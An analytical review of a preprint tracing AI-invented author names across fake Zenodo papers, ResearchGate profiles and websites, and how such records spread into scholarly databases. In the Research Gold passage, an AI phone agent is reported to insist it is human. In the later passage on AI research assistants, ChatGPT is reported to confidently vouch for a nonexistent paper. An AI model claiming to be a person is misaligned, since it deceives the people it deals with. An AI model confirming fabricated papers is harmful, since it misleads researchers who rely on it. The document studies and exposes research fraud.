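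The invented names could, however, be placeholders. Because the metadata stays editable, a seller could publish a paper under Elena Vasquez's name and later replace her with a customer, who would then have a paper that seemed to be several years old because of its date. But the PDFs have been fixed since mid-June, when Zenodo's 45-day limit on changing files ran out, so a name that appears in the record but not in the PDF would suggest a later sale. Brzozowski and Chung could test for this by comparing the author lists they downloaded with the current ones.

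Someone might instead have wanted citations. The papers cite real work, and a researcher cited in just one in ten of them would gain about 166 citations if a database counted them. Extracting all the references would show who benefits. Famous papers would probably come up often, because a language model tends to mention the best-known work on a subject. Repeated references to an obscure author, especially in papers on unrelated subjects, would be much more suspicious. Even then, the author might know nothing about it, since being cited by a fake paper is not evidence of having ordered it. Preprints by invented authors on SSRN, a site for sharing papers before review, also cited real researchers.

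Two details count against this motive. The "related identifiers" field, which is empty in all 1,655 records, can also hold the DOIs of works that a paper cites. A depositor who was already using a program could have filled it in automatically, which would have passed the citations to databases that use DataCite's metadata. Brzozowski and Chung also found that the records had not yet appeared in the "cited by" lists of real papers. The depositor may have been relying on search engines that read the reference lists in the PDFs, but by May 2026 nobody seems to have gained anything.

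The uploads could also be a form of search promotion. Abalkina says hijackers work hard to get their sites to the top of search results, and she advises genuine journals to compete with them there. Hundreds of pages on a respected repository might help a journal's title rank higher in searches, or make it look established to an author who checks it before paying. If the aim was to advertise a product or website, the papers or their descriptions should link to it or mention a company unrelated to the subject. Brzozowski and Chung do not report any such links, but they do not say that they looked for them.

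Finally, a developer might have been testing a program that writes and uploads papers. The one or two records a month in 2025 could equally have been early trials or unrelated. Zenodo runs a separate test site for software that uploads records, so a developer who only wanted to check that a program worked did not need to create permanent ones. A simple test would not need false dates from four different years either. A test of whether Zenodo would notice the deception makes more sense, but someone doing that as research would probably have published the result or asked Zenodo to remove the records afterwards. If the test was for a commercial tool, similar batches may have followed under other journal titles, which a search for these two titles in spring 2026 would not have found.

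## The same names on ResearchGate and other websites

On Zenodo, Brzozowski and Chung searched for journals and then counted the names. For ResearchGate and the rest of the web, they searched for the names directly, which is useful for finding examples but a poor way to measure how common they are. The ResearchGate papers are also the basis for the claim that the dates on such papers reveal when people were using a particular model.

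### What the web searches counted

The researchers ran the web searches in March 2026 through Serper, a service that lets programs retrieve Google results. Some queries combined two names with a word such as "podcast" or "university", while others searched for a name in page addresses. Each query could return up to 200 results. A program checked the title and short description that Google shows for each result. For the Claude and Gemini names, a result counted as a match only if it contained both names in the pair, but for GPT the name Elara Voss alone was enough.

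| Names | Addresses found | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen (Claude) | 515 | 460 | 89% |
| Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova (Gemini) | 714 | 441 | 62% |
| Elara Voss (GPT) | 816 | 816 | 100% |

These rates mostly reflect what the researchers typed into Google. A search for two names in quotation marks should return pages with both names, and the pages that failed the check may have had one of the names further down. Gemini's rate is lower at least partly because five of its nine queries included only one of the two names, so it isn't evidence that Gemini's two names are less closely linked than Claude's. The 100% for Elara Voss means that pages found by searching for her name contained her name. It is a little odd that all 816 results had it in the title or description, so the researchers may have removed any that didn't.

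The number of web addresses doesn't measure how common the names are, because it depends on how many queries Brzozowski and Chung wrote and how many results Google shows. They mention seven sets of queries but list only six, and they don't specify which sets produced the Claude total. One website can also account for dozens of addresses. Some of the pages are novels, where an invented name isn't deceptive, and others may be articles about the phenomenon, such as Max Read's newsletter on Elara Voss, which would match the queries just as a fake biography would.

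Estimating how common the names are would require a sample of pages chosen without regard to names, such as several thousand staff pages from a public web archive. An easier check would be to repeat the searches with equally ordinary pairs, such as Elena Ramirez and Marcus Liu, and compare the totals. The researchers made this kind of comparison for ResearchGate but not for the wider web. Even without it, 460 addresses is a lot for two people with no known connection, but the individual pages are better evidence.

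### Staff pages, a volcano site and website templates

The staff page of Threshold Clinic, a therapy practice in Toronto, lists Elena Vasquez, Sarah Chen and Amara Okonkwo, all names that Claude produces. Their portraits load directly from Unsplash, a free stock photo website. Brzozowski and Chung traced the portraits to their source pages and found that all three dated from 2019. Two were by the same photographer, and the third was a promotional image for LinkedIn.

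The researchers call this "unambiguous proof of fabrication". It is very good evidence that the photographs do not show the people named beside them, but weaker evidence that the therapists don't exist, because a real practice might use stock pictures until it has its own. Checking their qualifications would be a better test. The letters after the names, CPsych and RSW, indicate registration with professional regulators in Ontario, which keep public registers. The researchers do not report checking the registers.

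Another site, thoughtforge.me, presents Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen and Amara Okonkwo as its faculty. An image generator almost certainly made the portrait of Vasquez, in which a feather quill floats above the desk. A real teacher might use an AI-generated portrait, so the names are stronger evidence that the faculty is fictitious. Claude Opus 4 gave this trio or a close variant in a fifth of its answers about three experts, and three real colleagues are very unlikely to have exactly these names.

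Hablemosdevolcanes.com was originally a Spanish-language site about volcanoes. According to an English page now on the site, Dr. Elena Vasquez has spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo, a volcano in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Dr. Marcus Chen has studied eleven eruptions on four continents. The page is credited to a third expert, Dr. Marcus Thornfield. A volcanologist with that much fieldwork should have papers, a university page or at least a conference talk, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such person.

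This case shows that a website's age doesn't guarantee that its newer content is reliable. The researchers call the website a "zombie site", a legitimate site with AI-written pages added later, but they don't establish who added them. The original owners may have used a chatbot to fill out the site, or someone else may have bought the address after they gave it up, as hijackers did with the old address of the *Russian Law Journal*. Archived copies and the domain's registration history could help show which happened.

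The website templates have more serious consequences for the method. Framer, which provides website-building tools, has a marketplace where designers offer ready-made parts. The sample reviewers in one of these, an animated panel of customer testimonials, include Daniel Okonkwo, Victoria Chen, Marcus Reynolds and a brand strategist named Elena Vasquez. Brzozowski and Chung found similar placeholder names in a template from another company, Rocket.new.

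A bakery owner who installs such a panel and forgets to change the text will publish praise from Elena Vasquez without having used a language model. The name would then be a clue to how the designer made the template, not to who wrote the rest of the site. It would also be a poor guide to the page's age, because people can keep installing the same template for years. The researchers recognise that names can spread this way, but they also describe their examples as "independently produced", which pages built from the same template would not be.

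The photographs in the Framer panel match some of those on the clinic's staff page. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that both designers searched Unsplash for "professional woman" and took the top results. Both designers may also have used an AI coding tool that supplied the names and photo links together. In that case, the clinic's page might be an unfinished draft with sample staff, which would still mislead patients but would not show that anyone set out to invent a therapist.

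The same ambiguity affects testimonials. The researchers found Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen among the supposed customers of a web agency and a cybersecurity company, and they treat these testimonials as fabricated. But sample text that someone forgot to replace would look much the same. The customers would not exist in either case, but only deliberate fabrication is evidence of an intention to deceive.

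### Research Gold and the rumour about Alex Pretti

Journalists investigated two other cases involving Elena Vasquez and gathered evidence that did not depend on the name. 404 Media examined Research Gold, whose site listed her as founder and one of eight people on the main team, in *Company Offering ‘100% Human-Written, Never AI’ Medical Research Is Entirely AI*. The reporter searched for all eight and found no careers or publications that matched the site's descriptions. Their portraits were plainly AI-generated.

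The reporter also asked the company for a quote on a deliberately silly project, a review of how blogging affects children from birth to age five. The company immediately replied with an apparently AI-generated email asking how to define the audience, since children that young aren't readers in the usual sense. After one more exchange, it quoted $1,900. By phone, an AI agent called Sarah insisted that it was a real person.

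Research Gold had a second list of methodologists, who were real people. One of them, Jenny Berrio, told 404 Media that the site was using her name, photo and biography without her permission. The company removed that list shortly after the reporter spoke to her.

In *Fact Check*, published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Malashenko (2026) traced the rumour about Alex Pretti's dismissal, which Snopes also investigated, to a 27 January article on buzzreport247.com. In the article, Dr. Elena Vasquez ran a "Lakeshore Medical Center", but Malashenko could not find a hospital with that exact name in Minnesota on Google Maps. Pretti was employed at the Minneapolis VA Medical Center when he died. The article also got his age wrong and used an altered photograph of another man.

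A Facebook page that promoted the article had managers in Vietnam. Malashenko connects it to an operation that fact-checkers regard as a major source of AI-generated false stories. She did not use the name Elena Vasquez as a clue, but Brzozowski told Maiberg that searching Google for the ghost names had led to cases like this one. The search pointed to an article that fact-checkers had separately found to be false, which is good evidence that the names can help people find AI-written pages. It does not show how often such a search leads to real people instead, and the preprint gives no figure for that.

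Neither investigation identified which model generated the text. Claude is a reasonable guess because of the name, but someone could have copied the name from a template or an earlier article.

### The ResearchGate search

Brzozowski and Chung used the same Google service to search ResearchGate. They ran 36 queries, some for a single ghost name, some for two or three together, and some for surnames only, to catch papers on which the first names had changed. They removed duplicates and results that did not contain a target name, then reviewed the rest by hand and excluded authors with a traceable identity. This left 436 publication records.

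The manual review makes this figure more credible than the web totals. But the researchers do not report how many records they rejected or how long they looked for each author, which matters for a name as ordinary as Marcus Chen. The target name could also appear in a record's description instead of its author list. The 436 records should therefore be treated as suspected cases, and the preprint describes only a few of them. Aris Thorne has at least three papers, which list co-authors including Lena Petrova and Ben Carter and cite real work in chemistry and computer science. Marcus Chen has two, and his co-authors include Elena Rodriguez, the expert Claude used to invent most often.

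Most of the detailed evidence concerns a single profile, which by 15 May 2026 listed 35 papers, none with any citations. The profile's holder was the last author on all of them, a position that in many sciences goes to the head of the research group. The papers covered unrelated subjects, including oil refineries, agricultural advice, medical imaging and the security of Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across many computers. According to Brzozowski and Chung, at least three listed Elena Vasquez as a co-author. A paper on linking farmers to markets listed both her and Aris Thorne, although her name is typical of Claude and Thorne's is typical of Gemini.

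The researchers call this a "synthetic research group", but they also describe the profile as verified by an email address at a Nigerian university. According to a copy of ResearchGate's help text on a University of Baghdad website, published researchers without an institutional address can ask the site to review their details manually, so an institutional address replaces that closer check. The address suggests that whoever opened the account had access to a university mailbox, but it doesn't verify the co-authors or the papers. The account holder may well be a real person, and the preprint does not show otherwise.

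The profile's papers are dated from August 2023 to April 2026, about one a month. A busy group leader could manage that, so the number is not suspicious in itself. The range of subjects and the co-authors are much harder to explain. The profile's holder could have added invented colleagues to AI-written papers, or bought the papers from someone who had. The lack of citations to the papers doesn't rule out a citation scheme, because fake papers can exist to benefit the people they cite.

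The producer of a paper with both a Claude name and a Gemini name did not necessarily use both models. Once the names were on the web, anybody could copy them, and later models could learn them from training data. Some of the preprint's sorting is also questionable. The researchers' program classed the profile holder's name as a Claude name, although it was not among the nine names they had tracked in the models' answers. Any page naming both the holder and Aris Thorne would therefore count as combining two model families, even without Elena Vasquez.

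One of the search queries was for this profile holder's name alone, and three combined it with Claude names. If all 35 papers are among the 436 records, they make up 8% of the total.

### The rise from December 2025

Brzozowski and Chung had dates for 239 of the 436 records. They counted those by month and compared the results with a control group meant to represent similar surnames that language models don't favour.

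| Ghost surname | Control surname |
|---|---|
| Vasquez | Ramirez |
| Chen | Liu |
| Okafor | Eze |
| Thorne | Fletcher |
| Petrova | Ivanova |
| Voss | Weber |

From 2024, the control surnames appeared on between 2 and 11 pages a month. The ghost surnames started at a similar level, rose sharply in December 2025 and reached 62 pages in April 2026. The researchers call the contrast "unambiguous", but the two searches differed greatly in size.

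| | Ghost names | Control surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 36 | 15 |
| Pages of results for each query | 3 | 1 |
| Results on each page | 10 | 10 |
| Most results possible | 1,080 | 150 |
| Type of query | Full names and surnames | Pairs of surnames |

These are the default settings in the appendix, and they allowed the ghost search to collect about seven times as many results as the control searches. Tripling the control counts to account for the extra pages would give a range of 6 to 33, still well below 62. Accounting for the extra queries as well would give 14 to 79. That adjustment is probably too large, since additional queries often return the same pages, but it shows that the gap between 11 and 62 means little by itself.

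The limit on results also restricts the control counts. If all 150 possible results were different papers, they would average about five a month over the 28 months from January 2024 to April 2026. The control searches could have found many more in a single month only if many of the papers came from that month.

Still, the different sizes of the two searches cannot explain the whole contrast, because the ghost results were also more concentrated in recent months. April 2026 accounts for 26% of the dated ghost records. The same share of 150 control results would be 39, or about 21 if only 55% of them had dates, but no month had more than 11 control results.

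The two groups' dates might differ because the searches used different types of query. Thousands of ResearchGate pages probably contain both "Liu" and "Weber", if only in their reference lists, and the control search took the ten that Google ranked highest. A new paper had little chance of being among them. Few pages contain "Aris Thorne", so a new paper with that name could easily appear in the first 30 results. Brzozowski and Chung argue that any preference Google has for recent pages would affect both groups equally because they ran the searches in the same session. That would be true only if similar numbers of older pages matched the queries in both groups.

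The rule for counting pages is another problem. The researchers describe their graph as showing surnames that occur together, but according to the appendix, a page needed only one ghost surname to count. Chen is among the most common surnames in the world, and Voss is an ordinary German one. The researchers concluded that Elara Voss was an older ghost name because Voss had the highest count before 2025, but real scientists called Voss could produce the same result if the manual review missed them.

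Papers with ghost names probably became more common on ResearchGate in this period, because the same queries found few with earlier dates. The size of the increase is much less certain. For example, if the site removes fake papers when people report them, many older ones would have disappeared before the search, which would make the increase look larger. A fairer control would use full names such as Elena Ramirez and Aris Fletcher, with the same number of queries and results for each.

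### Whether the dates reveal the model

The abstract describes the dates on these papers as "a reliable temporal proxy for model deployment windows", meaning that they would show when a given model was in use. For that to be true, each model's names would have to become common at a different time, following that model's release. Instead, all six surnames became more common at the same time, in December 2025. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge in the body of the paper that this "rules out model-specific deployment windows as the proximate cause", which contradicts their abstract.

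They suggest that a wave of people producing fake papers began using names from several models at once. That is possible, but the search method also made the counts for different surnames more likely to rise together. Many queries combined two ghost surnames, often from different companies' models, so a page that came up for "Vasquez" and "Thorne" added one to the count for each. A single prolific uploader who mixed the names, as on the profile with 35 papers, could therefore raise several lines on the graph at once.

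The researchers also point out that the December increase came about seven months after the release of Claude Sonnet 4, the version most likely to use the name Elena Vasquez. They think people needed this time to adopt the model, produce papers and upload them, and that Google then needed time to index the pages. But indexing happens after an upload, so it cannot delay the upload date. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which also often used her name, came out much closer to December, in October and November respectively. The increase could fit any of the three releases, depending on the delay assumed.

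The dates of some papers are hard to explain. The paper about farmers and another about Linux security list Elena Vasquez as an author and are dated October 2024, seven months before Sonnet 4 came out. Either an earlier version of Claude supplied her name or the dates are wrong. The researchers tested only models from May 2025 onward, so their results don't rule out an earlier version.

The dates may be wrong. Brzozowski and Chung took them from a field called "citation_publication_date" in each page's code. They state that ResearchGate fills it in at upload, so users cannot backdate it, but the field's name suggests a publication date. In *ResearchGate Citation Downloads considered Broken*, the blogger renerocksai shows a citation that ResearchGate generated for a conference paper and dated January 2001, years before the site opened in 2008. That date came from a different feature, so it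 doesn't settle the question. Checking the field on a few papers published before 2008 would, because a date earlier than the site itself cannot be an upload date.

If the field does record uploads, it gives the latest date by which someone could have written the paper. The preprint wrongly calls this date a "lower-bound", which would mean the earliest date. The earliest possible date would have to come from the model's release, but a name can identify the model only if the writer took the name directly from that model's output and not from a template, a web page or someone else's fake paper.

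## How a false record can reach search engines and citation databases

A fake paper on ResearchGate reaches other services mainly when a search engine finds its page. A Zenodo upload can spread further, because its DOI comes with an entry in DataCite's database, and other databases copy those entries automatically. Brzozowski and Chung warn that this route could contaminate the scholarly record on a large scale, but they write that it had not done so by May 2026. Their evidence that it had not is thin, because they name only one database they searched for the records.

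### From Zenodo to other databases

When a depositor publishes a record, Zenodo sends the title, author names, dates and other metadata to DataCite to register the DOI. DataCite requires certain fields but does not check whether the journal exists or the author is a real person. It then makes the metadata public through an API. Programs can use the API to collect every record added or changed since a given time, a bulk process librarians call harvesting.

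OpenAIRE, a European organisation that promotes open science, harvests DataCite to build a catalogue called the OpenAIRE Graph. OpenAIRE's documentation describes requesting all records updated between two times, so that each harvest can continue from the last. At least some Zenodo records reach the catalogue. For example, the Zenodo page for *Sneaked references data*, by Labbé, Magazinov and Tkaczyk (2024), is labelled "Indexed in OpenAIRE".

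Databases can also collect records directly from Zenodo. In the blog post *Zenodo performance*, the repository asks anyone running a crawler, harvester or AI system to use its bulk-access options where they can.

Removing a record does not remove the copies in other databases. According to DataCite's *Best Practices for Tombstone Pages*, nobody can delete a DataCite DOI. A repository that withdraws an item can hide the DOI from DataCite's search results and public API, according to DataCite's *DOI Persistence*, but the link still works and should lead to a notice about the removal. The operators of every database with a copy then have to find out about the withdrawal and act on it.

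OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that competes with Scopus and Web of Science, deleted 187,452 works it had copied from Zenodo because Zenodo had deleted the originals, according to July 2024 release notes that Schubert (2026) quoted in a post to OpenAlex's discussion group. The quoted notes give no reason for Zenodo's deletions, so these works may not have been fake.

### What OpenAlex and the search engines accept

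OpenAlex can receive the false records from either DataCite or Zenodo, since OpenAlex's *How it's built* lists both among its sources. According to OpenAlex's *Repositories*, OpenAlex checks about 5,000 repository addresses daily and collects anything that has changed since the last successful visit. It goes by the date the repository changed a record, not the publication date the depositor entered, so a paper uploaded in March 2026 and dated 2021 would still count as new.

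OpenAlex next tries to match the record to a paper it already has, preferably by DOI. If it finds a match, it adds the repository's copy to the existing entry. A record whose only DOI comes from the repository, as is the case for all 1,655, looks like a different paper, so OpenAlex gives it its own entry.

OpenAlex has no quality check that would keep false records out. It aims to cover all scholarly works and leaves users to filter the results, partly because stricter databases often miss research from poorer countries or in languages other than English. It also argues that users can remove a bad paper from their results but cannot add a good one that the database left out. This policy is reasonable for a catalogue, but it means that a paper's presence in OpenAlex is almost no evidence that the paper is genuine.

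Whether an ordinary user would see the records depends on when OpenAlex collected them. OpenAlex added more than 190 million works on 4 November 2025, including everything in DataCite, according to its *xpac*. Because the metadata was often poor, it put these works in a separate "expansion" collection, which searches leave out unless the user asks for it. But according to *Repositories*, unmatched records harvested since then go into the main collection. If so, searches would by default hide the few false records from before that date and show the hundreds from March and April 2026. OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus* describes unmatched repository records as part of the hidden collection and mentions no such change, so only a search for the DOIs would show which records are visible.

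Google Scholar can list a paper without DataCite because its software reads bibliographic details directly from publishers' and repositories' web pages. Tay (2025), a librarian, explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when a reference in an indexed paper matches nothing in Google Scholar, the search engine may also create a short entry marked "[CITATION]". One of the Zenodo papers could therefore appear in Google Scholar if genuine papers began citing it, even if the search engine had never read its Zenodo page. Tay found that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create such entries.

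Semantic Scholar, run by the Allen Institute for AI, collects papers from publishers, repositories and the web. It has none of the 1,655 records, but this is hard to interpret because Brzozowski and Chung do not discuss whether it normally collects papers from Zenodo.

### How an invented author gets a profile

A catalogue has to decide whether two papers by "J. Smith" have the same author. OpenAlex uses a machine-learning model that weighs the similarity of the names, shared co-authors, institutions, research topics, citation patterns and ORCID numbers, according to OpenAlex's *Disambiguation*. The model groups papers that seem to have the same author, and each group becomes an author profile with its own number.

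The model assigns papers to people but does not test whether those people exist. OpenAlex sets aside papers with no author name, or with a phrase such as "Unknown Author", but this would not exclude a plausible name like Elena Vasquez. The model could group the 77 Zenodo papers credited to that name into a single profile of a very productive researcher. It could also split them into several profiles, because they may cover both materials science and computing and might have few co-authors in common.

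If a real Elena Vasquez works in one of those fields, OpenAlex might add the false papers to her profile. The name and topic would match, and if the Zenodo records do not give an institution, OpenAlex would have less information to distinguish her from the invented author. She would seem to have written dozens of fake papers, which could look like misconduct. An ORCID number might not protect her. OpenAlex warns that it can merge two authors even when they have different numbers, and an invented author probably has none. In September 2026 it moved papers listed in researchers' public ORCID records to their main profiles, but that would not remove papers a researcher had never listed.

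OpenAlex has confused real people in this way. Summers (2024, *ORCID assignment*) reported that a paper by Abby C. King of the University of Haifa carried the ORCID number of Abby King at Stanford. Goldberg (2025, *Walden (v2) misattributions/ambiguation of authors?*) complained that his ORCID number was on a profile under someone else's name, which listed papers that seemed to be by at least three people.

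OpenAlex sometimes misidentifies authors, partly because an ORCID profile lists a person's papers without specifying which author on each paper is that person. Priem (2024), writing for OpenAlex in *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, explained that OpenAlex has to work this out from the names, and called the resulting errors relatively rare. The broader study *OpenAlex* (2025) also found problems with author identification, and many records with no affiliation.

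OpenAIRE's method is less likely to confuse an invented author with a real one. According to OpenAIRE's *ORCID enrichment*, the method starts with the papers listed in a person's ORCID profile and then looks for that person among each paper's authors. A false paper credited to Elena Vasquez would get a real researcher's ORCID number only if that researcher's profile listed the paper. In Google Scholar, researchers set up their own profiles but can let the site add new papers automatically, which may add a namesake's papers.

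### What had happened by May 2026

Brzozowski and Chung found that all 1,655 DOIs were active in DataCite and that Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the records. They write that the false records did not yet appear in the "cited by" lists of real papers, but do not say whose lists they checked. No later check of OpenAlex, OpenAIRE or Google Scholar appears to have been published.

| Service | Likely source of Zenodo records | How it links papers to authors | Status of the 1,655 records |
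|---|---|---|---|
| DataCite | Zenodo | Keeps the names that Zenodo sends | All active in May 2026 |
| OpenAIRE | DataCite | Adds ORCID numbers from researchers' profiles | Unknown |
| OpenAlex | Zenodo and DataCite | Groups papers automatically | Unknown |
| Google Scholar | Zenodo's web pages | Researchers set up their own profiles | Unknown |
| Semantic Scholar | Unclear | Groups papers automatically | None indexed in May 2026 |

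The conclusion that the contamination "has not yet propagated" is therefore too broad. It holds for Semantic Scholar, but if OpenAlex harvested records as its documentation describes, the records were probably in OpenAlex before Brzozowski and Chung finished their paper. Anyone can check this by searching OpenAlex, which is free, for the public DOIs.

The false records' absence from Semantic Scholar may not last either. Nearly all of them had been on Zenodo for only one to three months, so the search engine might not have reached them yet. Looking up a few hundred genuine papers uploaded to Zenodo in the same weeks would help test this. If those were missing too, the false records' absence would be due to timing or coverage, and would not be a sign that they had been identified as false there.

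While reviewing Semantic Scholar records by hand, Brzozowski and Chung found two other papers credited to an invented author, both under a single author number. The author was Elara Voss, the name that GPT models tend to produce. One paper, which lists her as the only author, has a genuine DOI and comes from a conference in North Macedonia. The researchers describe it as "empty". The other falsely connects her with the Max Planck institutes in Germany and appeared in a journal on Beall's list of suspected predatory publishers.

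These two papers can't be among the 1,655, since Semantic Scholar had none of those. Readers could easily combine the two findings because Maiberg's article mentions Semantic Scholar straight after the Zenodo DOIs. The Elara Voss papers show that an invented author can get a profile in a major search engine, but they came from a conference and a journal, so they aren't evidence that search engines index Zenodo records.

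### Zenodo's limits on search visibility

Zenodo tries to make uploads by unapproved users harder to find. In *How does Zenodo deal with spam?*, it says that it limits the "visibility and distribution" of their content, for example by keeping it out of search engines. Approval does not require much. *What are the criteria for a user to be safelisted?* explains that Zenodo approves everyone who has submitted content that an automated or human review does not identify as spam, and that this is not a judgement of the content's quality. The software may approve an account the moment its owner publishes something. If it refers the account to a person instead, the review normally takes less than a week, according to *How long does it take to be safelisted?*

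Zenodo does not say whether it also withholds metadata from DataCite during this time. The word "distribution" could cover this, but the only examples concern search engines. The 1,655 records suggest that the limits make little difference to harvesting, since either Zenodo had not approved the depositors and the metadata reached DataCite anyway, or it had approved them and the limits no longer applied.

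But the limits could make the records seem less widespread than they are. A Google search for one of the papers may find nothing even though a catalogue that harvests DataCite already has it. Google Scholar may also miss much of Zenodo for other reasons. On a forum run by NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, one participant complained that Google Scholar did not index Zenodo at all, though the post is undated and this may have changed.

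### Unknown authors at Stockholm University

False papers can spread to databases such as OpenAlex once they have DOIs, as a case from February 2025 shows. Gabor Schubert, of Stockholm University's library, was checking how well OpenAlex covered the university's research when he found nine strange articles from 2023 and 2024. In *"Ghost authors" at Stockholm University in OpenAlex*, Schubert (2025) reported that the articles listed authors at the university, but he was almost certain that none of them worked there. One was named Thomas Edison. One article listed three well-known Swedish politicians with an extra surname added to each, such as "Jimmie Åkesson Bungay". Lina Karlsson was more believable, since both names are common in Sweden, but nobody at the university had that name.

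Most of the articles were in Indonesian journals. Schubert had only an impression that the writing was somewhat AI-generated, and none of the names he listed is a known ghost name. The case does show that a catalogue can attach unknown people to a real university. OpenAlex matches the text of an affiliation to an institution, so typing "Stockholm University" next to an invented name may be enough to add a paper to the university's output.

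These articles had Crossref DOIs, so filtering out Zenodo DOIs would not have excluded them. Schubert found the article with the altered politicians' names in two other large databases. Lens also linked it to Stockholm University, while Dimensions listed it without an affiliation.

He suggested that someone might have wanted to manipulate citation counts, or that the journals might have needed articles to attract real authors who would pay. A Crossref employee replied that colleagues had opened an investigation and were already looking into a nanotechnology journal that another participant had mentioned. A single false paper can count more than once. One article from the nanotechnology journal, by an apparently invented German author, was in OpenAlex three times under different DOIs, two of which led nowhere.

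Databases were already accepting invented researchers at real universities before today's language models made such names easier to produce. Retraction Watch's *What's in a name?* (2023) described a "Benjamin Badami" at the University of Georgia and a "Scott Mizzi" at Northeastern University, neither of whom was on the university's website. In 2022, the publisher SAGE retracted papers because it could not confirm that a "G Jimenez" worked at the institution listed.

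### Effects on citations and searches

False papers can raise the citation counts of the work they cite. OpenAlex takes references from a record's metadata and, for open papers, from the PDF, then adds a citation to each work it can match. If each of the 1,655 papers cited 20 works that OpenAlex could match, they would add 33,100 citations. That many could greatly increase the citation counts of a few obscure researchers, but would hardly matter if spread across thousands of famous papers. No one has shown that either has happened.

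The false dates could cause more trouble in searches than the citations do. A researcher who wants to avoid AI-generated papers might search only for work published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A database that relied on the typed dates would return every Zenodo record dated 2020 or 2021. The same problem could affect a systematic review, in which researchers try to collect every study on a question, though a careful reviewer who read one of these papers should notice something wrong.

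Some services remove doubtful material before users see it. Keenious, a research tool that uses OpenAlex's data, leaves out what it calls document mills, which are outlets that charge authors and publish without meaningful review. It recognises them partly by their low citation rates and inconsistent range of subjects. This works better for a journal than for Zenodo, because Zenodo covers every subject and excluding it would remove a great deal of genuine research along with the false records.

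### AI research assistants

AI tools for finding literature could also cite the records. Tay writes that most start-ups in this field, which include Elicit, Consensus and Undermind, rely on Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or both. Such tools can nearly eliminate made-up references by not letting the language model write references. The software gives each passage it retrieves a code, and the model cites the passage by that code. A separate program then checks that the code exists and replaces it with the reference stored in the database.

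If the database contains a false record, this method will cite it accurately. The program correctly confirms that Elena Vasquez's paper has an entry, then copies her name and the journal's. Tay acknowledges this weakness, noting that an entirely AI-generated paper can have a PDF and a DOI. He also writes that OpenAlex used to index only works it could match with Crossref, which would have kept out most Zenodo records. But OpenAlex deleted 187,452 Zenodo works in 2024, which suggests that the rule was never that strict.

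Chatbots that search the open web can also wrongly confirm that a nonexistent paper is real. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-5.2, to find a paper that did not exist but had 43 citations in Google Scholar. It confidently said the paper was real and gave as its source a page from a journal that had cited it. A paid version sometimes recognised the fake, depending on the prompt. Newer models may do better, and the Zenodo case is different because the papers exist. There is no published example of an AI assistant citing any of the 1,655 records.

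### Ghost names in training data

Brzozowski warned Maiberg that names will become a weaker clue to which model wrote a text as other companies' models learn them from the web. Suppose, for illustration, that people use Claude, Gemini and GPT equally often to invent experts, and that Claude uses the name Elena Vasquez 10% of the time while the other two use it 0.1% of the time. A text with her name then has a 98% chance of being from Claude. If the other two begin to use the name 2% of the time, the chance falls to 71%. The name would still be a sign that a machine wrote the text, and it would appear in more of the other models' output.

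The Zenodo papers alone are unlikely to have much influence on this. If they average 5,000 words, they contain about 8 million words, less than one in every 100,000 words of a trillion-word training set. Tay doubts, for the same reason, that models learn non-existent references from other people's mistakes, though he knows of no study that has tested this. The names appear far more often in the pages, books and templates elsewhere on the web.

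A small amount of text can affect a model more if developers use it late in training. The models that reproduced the name Dr. Elena Rodriguez had learned it this way. A developer who fine-tunes a new model on Claude's output could therefore pass on the names Claude uses most often, even if none of them appeared on the web.

Claude's use of the name Elena Vasquez fell between May 2025 and April 2026, while pages containing the name were accumulating online. So far, this does not suggest a strong feedback loop. Anthropic may have counteracted the effect, or the newer text may not have reached the training data yet.

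Brzozowski and Chung probably already have unpublished data that could better test whether Claude's names are spreading to other companies' models, because the GPT versions they questioned date from June 2023 to March 2026. If the names are spreading, "Elena Vasquez" should appear more often in output from the latest GPT versions than in output from versions released before the name became common online.

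## Checks that could catch such records, and what repositories do

Other databases can copy a Zenodo record soon after it goes online, so a check is most useful before publication or immediately afterwards. Several possible checks are based on the journal, the pace of the uploads or the people involved, so nobody has to judge the science in a paper. These checks would have had very different results with the 1,655 records.

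### Checking the journal

Zenodo's form accepts any text as a journal title. Software could look up the title in a registry, along with the ISSN if the depositor enters one, and warn about anything it can't find. This would take few resources. The title *Journal of Computer Engineering* would probably have triggered a warning, since Brzozowski and Chung found no exact match for it in Crossref.

A good registry would accept *Journal of Functional Materials* because it is the title of a real Chinese journal. The software would then have to check each paper against the contents of the issue it names, and some journals publish those contents only in print.

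Checking records against Retraction Watch's list of hijacked journals would help a little. But a hijacked journal and its imitation share a title, so a match would also flag researchers who had published in the real one. Being indexed in a commercial database doesn't guarantee that a journal is sound either. In May 2025, Retraction Watch reported that Scopus had indexed a journal with a fake editorial board and a sham archive, and had removed it when the site asked.

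A stricter rule would require a publisher's DOI for anything a depositor labels a journal article. It would have stopped all 1,655 records, but it would also block every article from genuine journals that get their DOIs from Zenodo, such as the *Latin-American Journal of Computing*. The software would also need to compare the title and authors with the publisher's metadata, or a depositor could enter the DOI of somebody else's paper. A depositor could still get around the rule by calling the paper a preprint, but that would be an improvement because the paper would no longer appear to have been published in a journal years ago.

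The rule would miss invented authors whose papers have a publisher's DOI, like the unknown researchers at Stockholm University. *Schneider Shorts* (2025), a column on research misconduct in the blog For Better Science, describes papers that seem to exist only to carry citations and whose authors appear to be fictional. One, credited to a supposed couple at a university in Kyiv, appeared in a journal from the major publisher Taylor & Francis.

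### Flagging unusual upload rates

The two journal titles appeared on one or two Zenodo records a month through 2025, then on 991 in March 2026. If records arrived independently at an average of two a month, a month with ten or more would occur by chance only about once in 21,500 months. If the March uploads were evenly spread, an alarm set at ten records a month would have gone off on the first day, with more than 1,600 records still to come.

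Genuine uploads often arrive together, however. A journal that archives an old issue may add 20 papers in an afternoon, and Plazi's biodiversity collection takes in whole back catalogues. Zenodo's rules already require permission for bulk deposits, so it could exempt journals that have permission and hold other bulk uploads until a moderator has looked at them. This seems the most promising check, because it would enforce an existing rule and not depend on anybody's name.

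A depositor who knew the limit could stay below it by inventing 200 journals with eight papers each. That would take more work and be less convincing, since a journal with only eight papers hardly looks established. Spreading the uploads over many accounts would not help if the software counted them by journal title.

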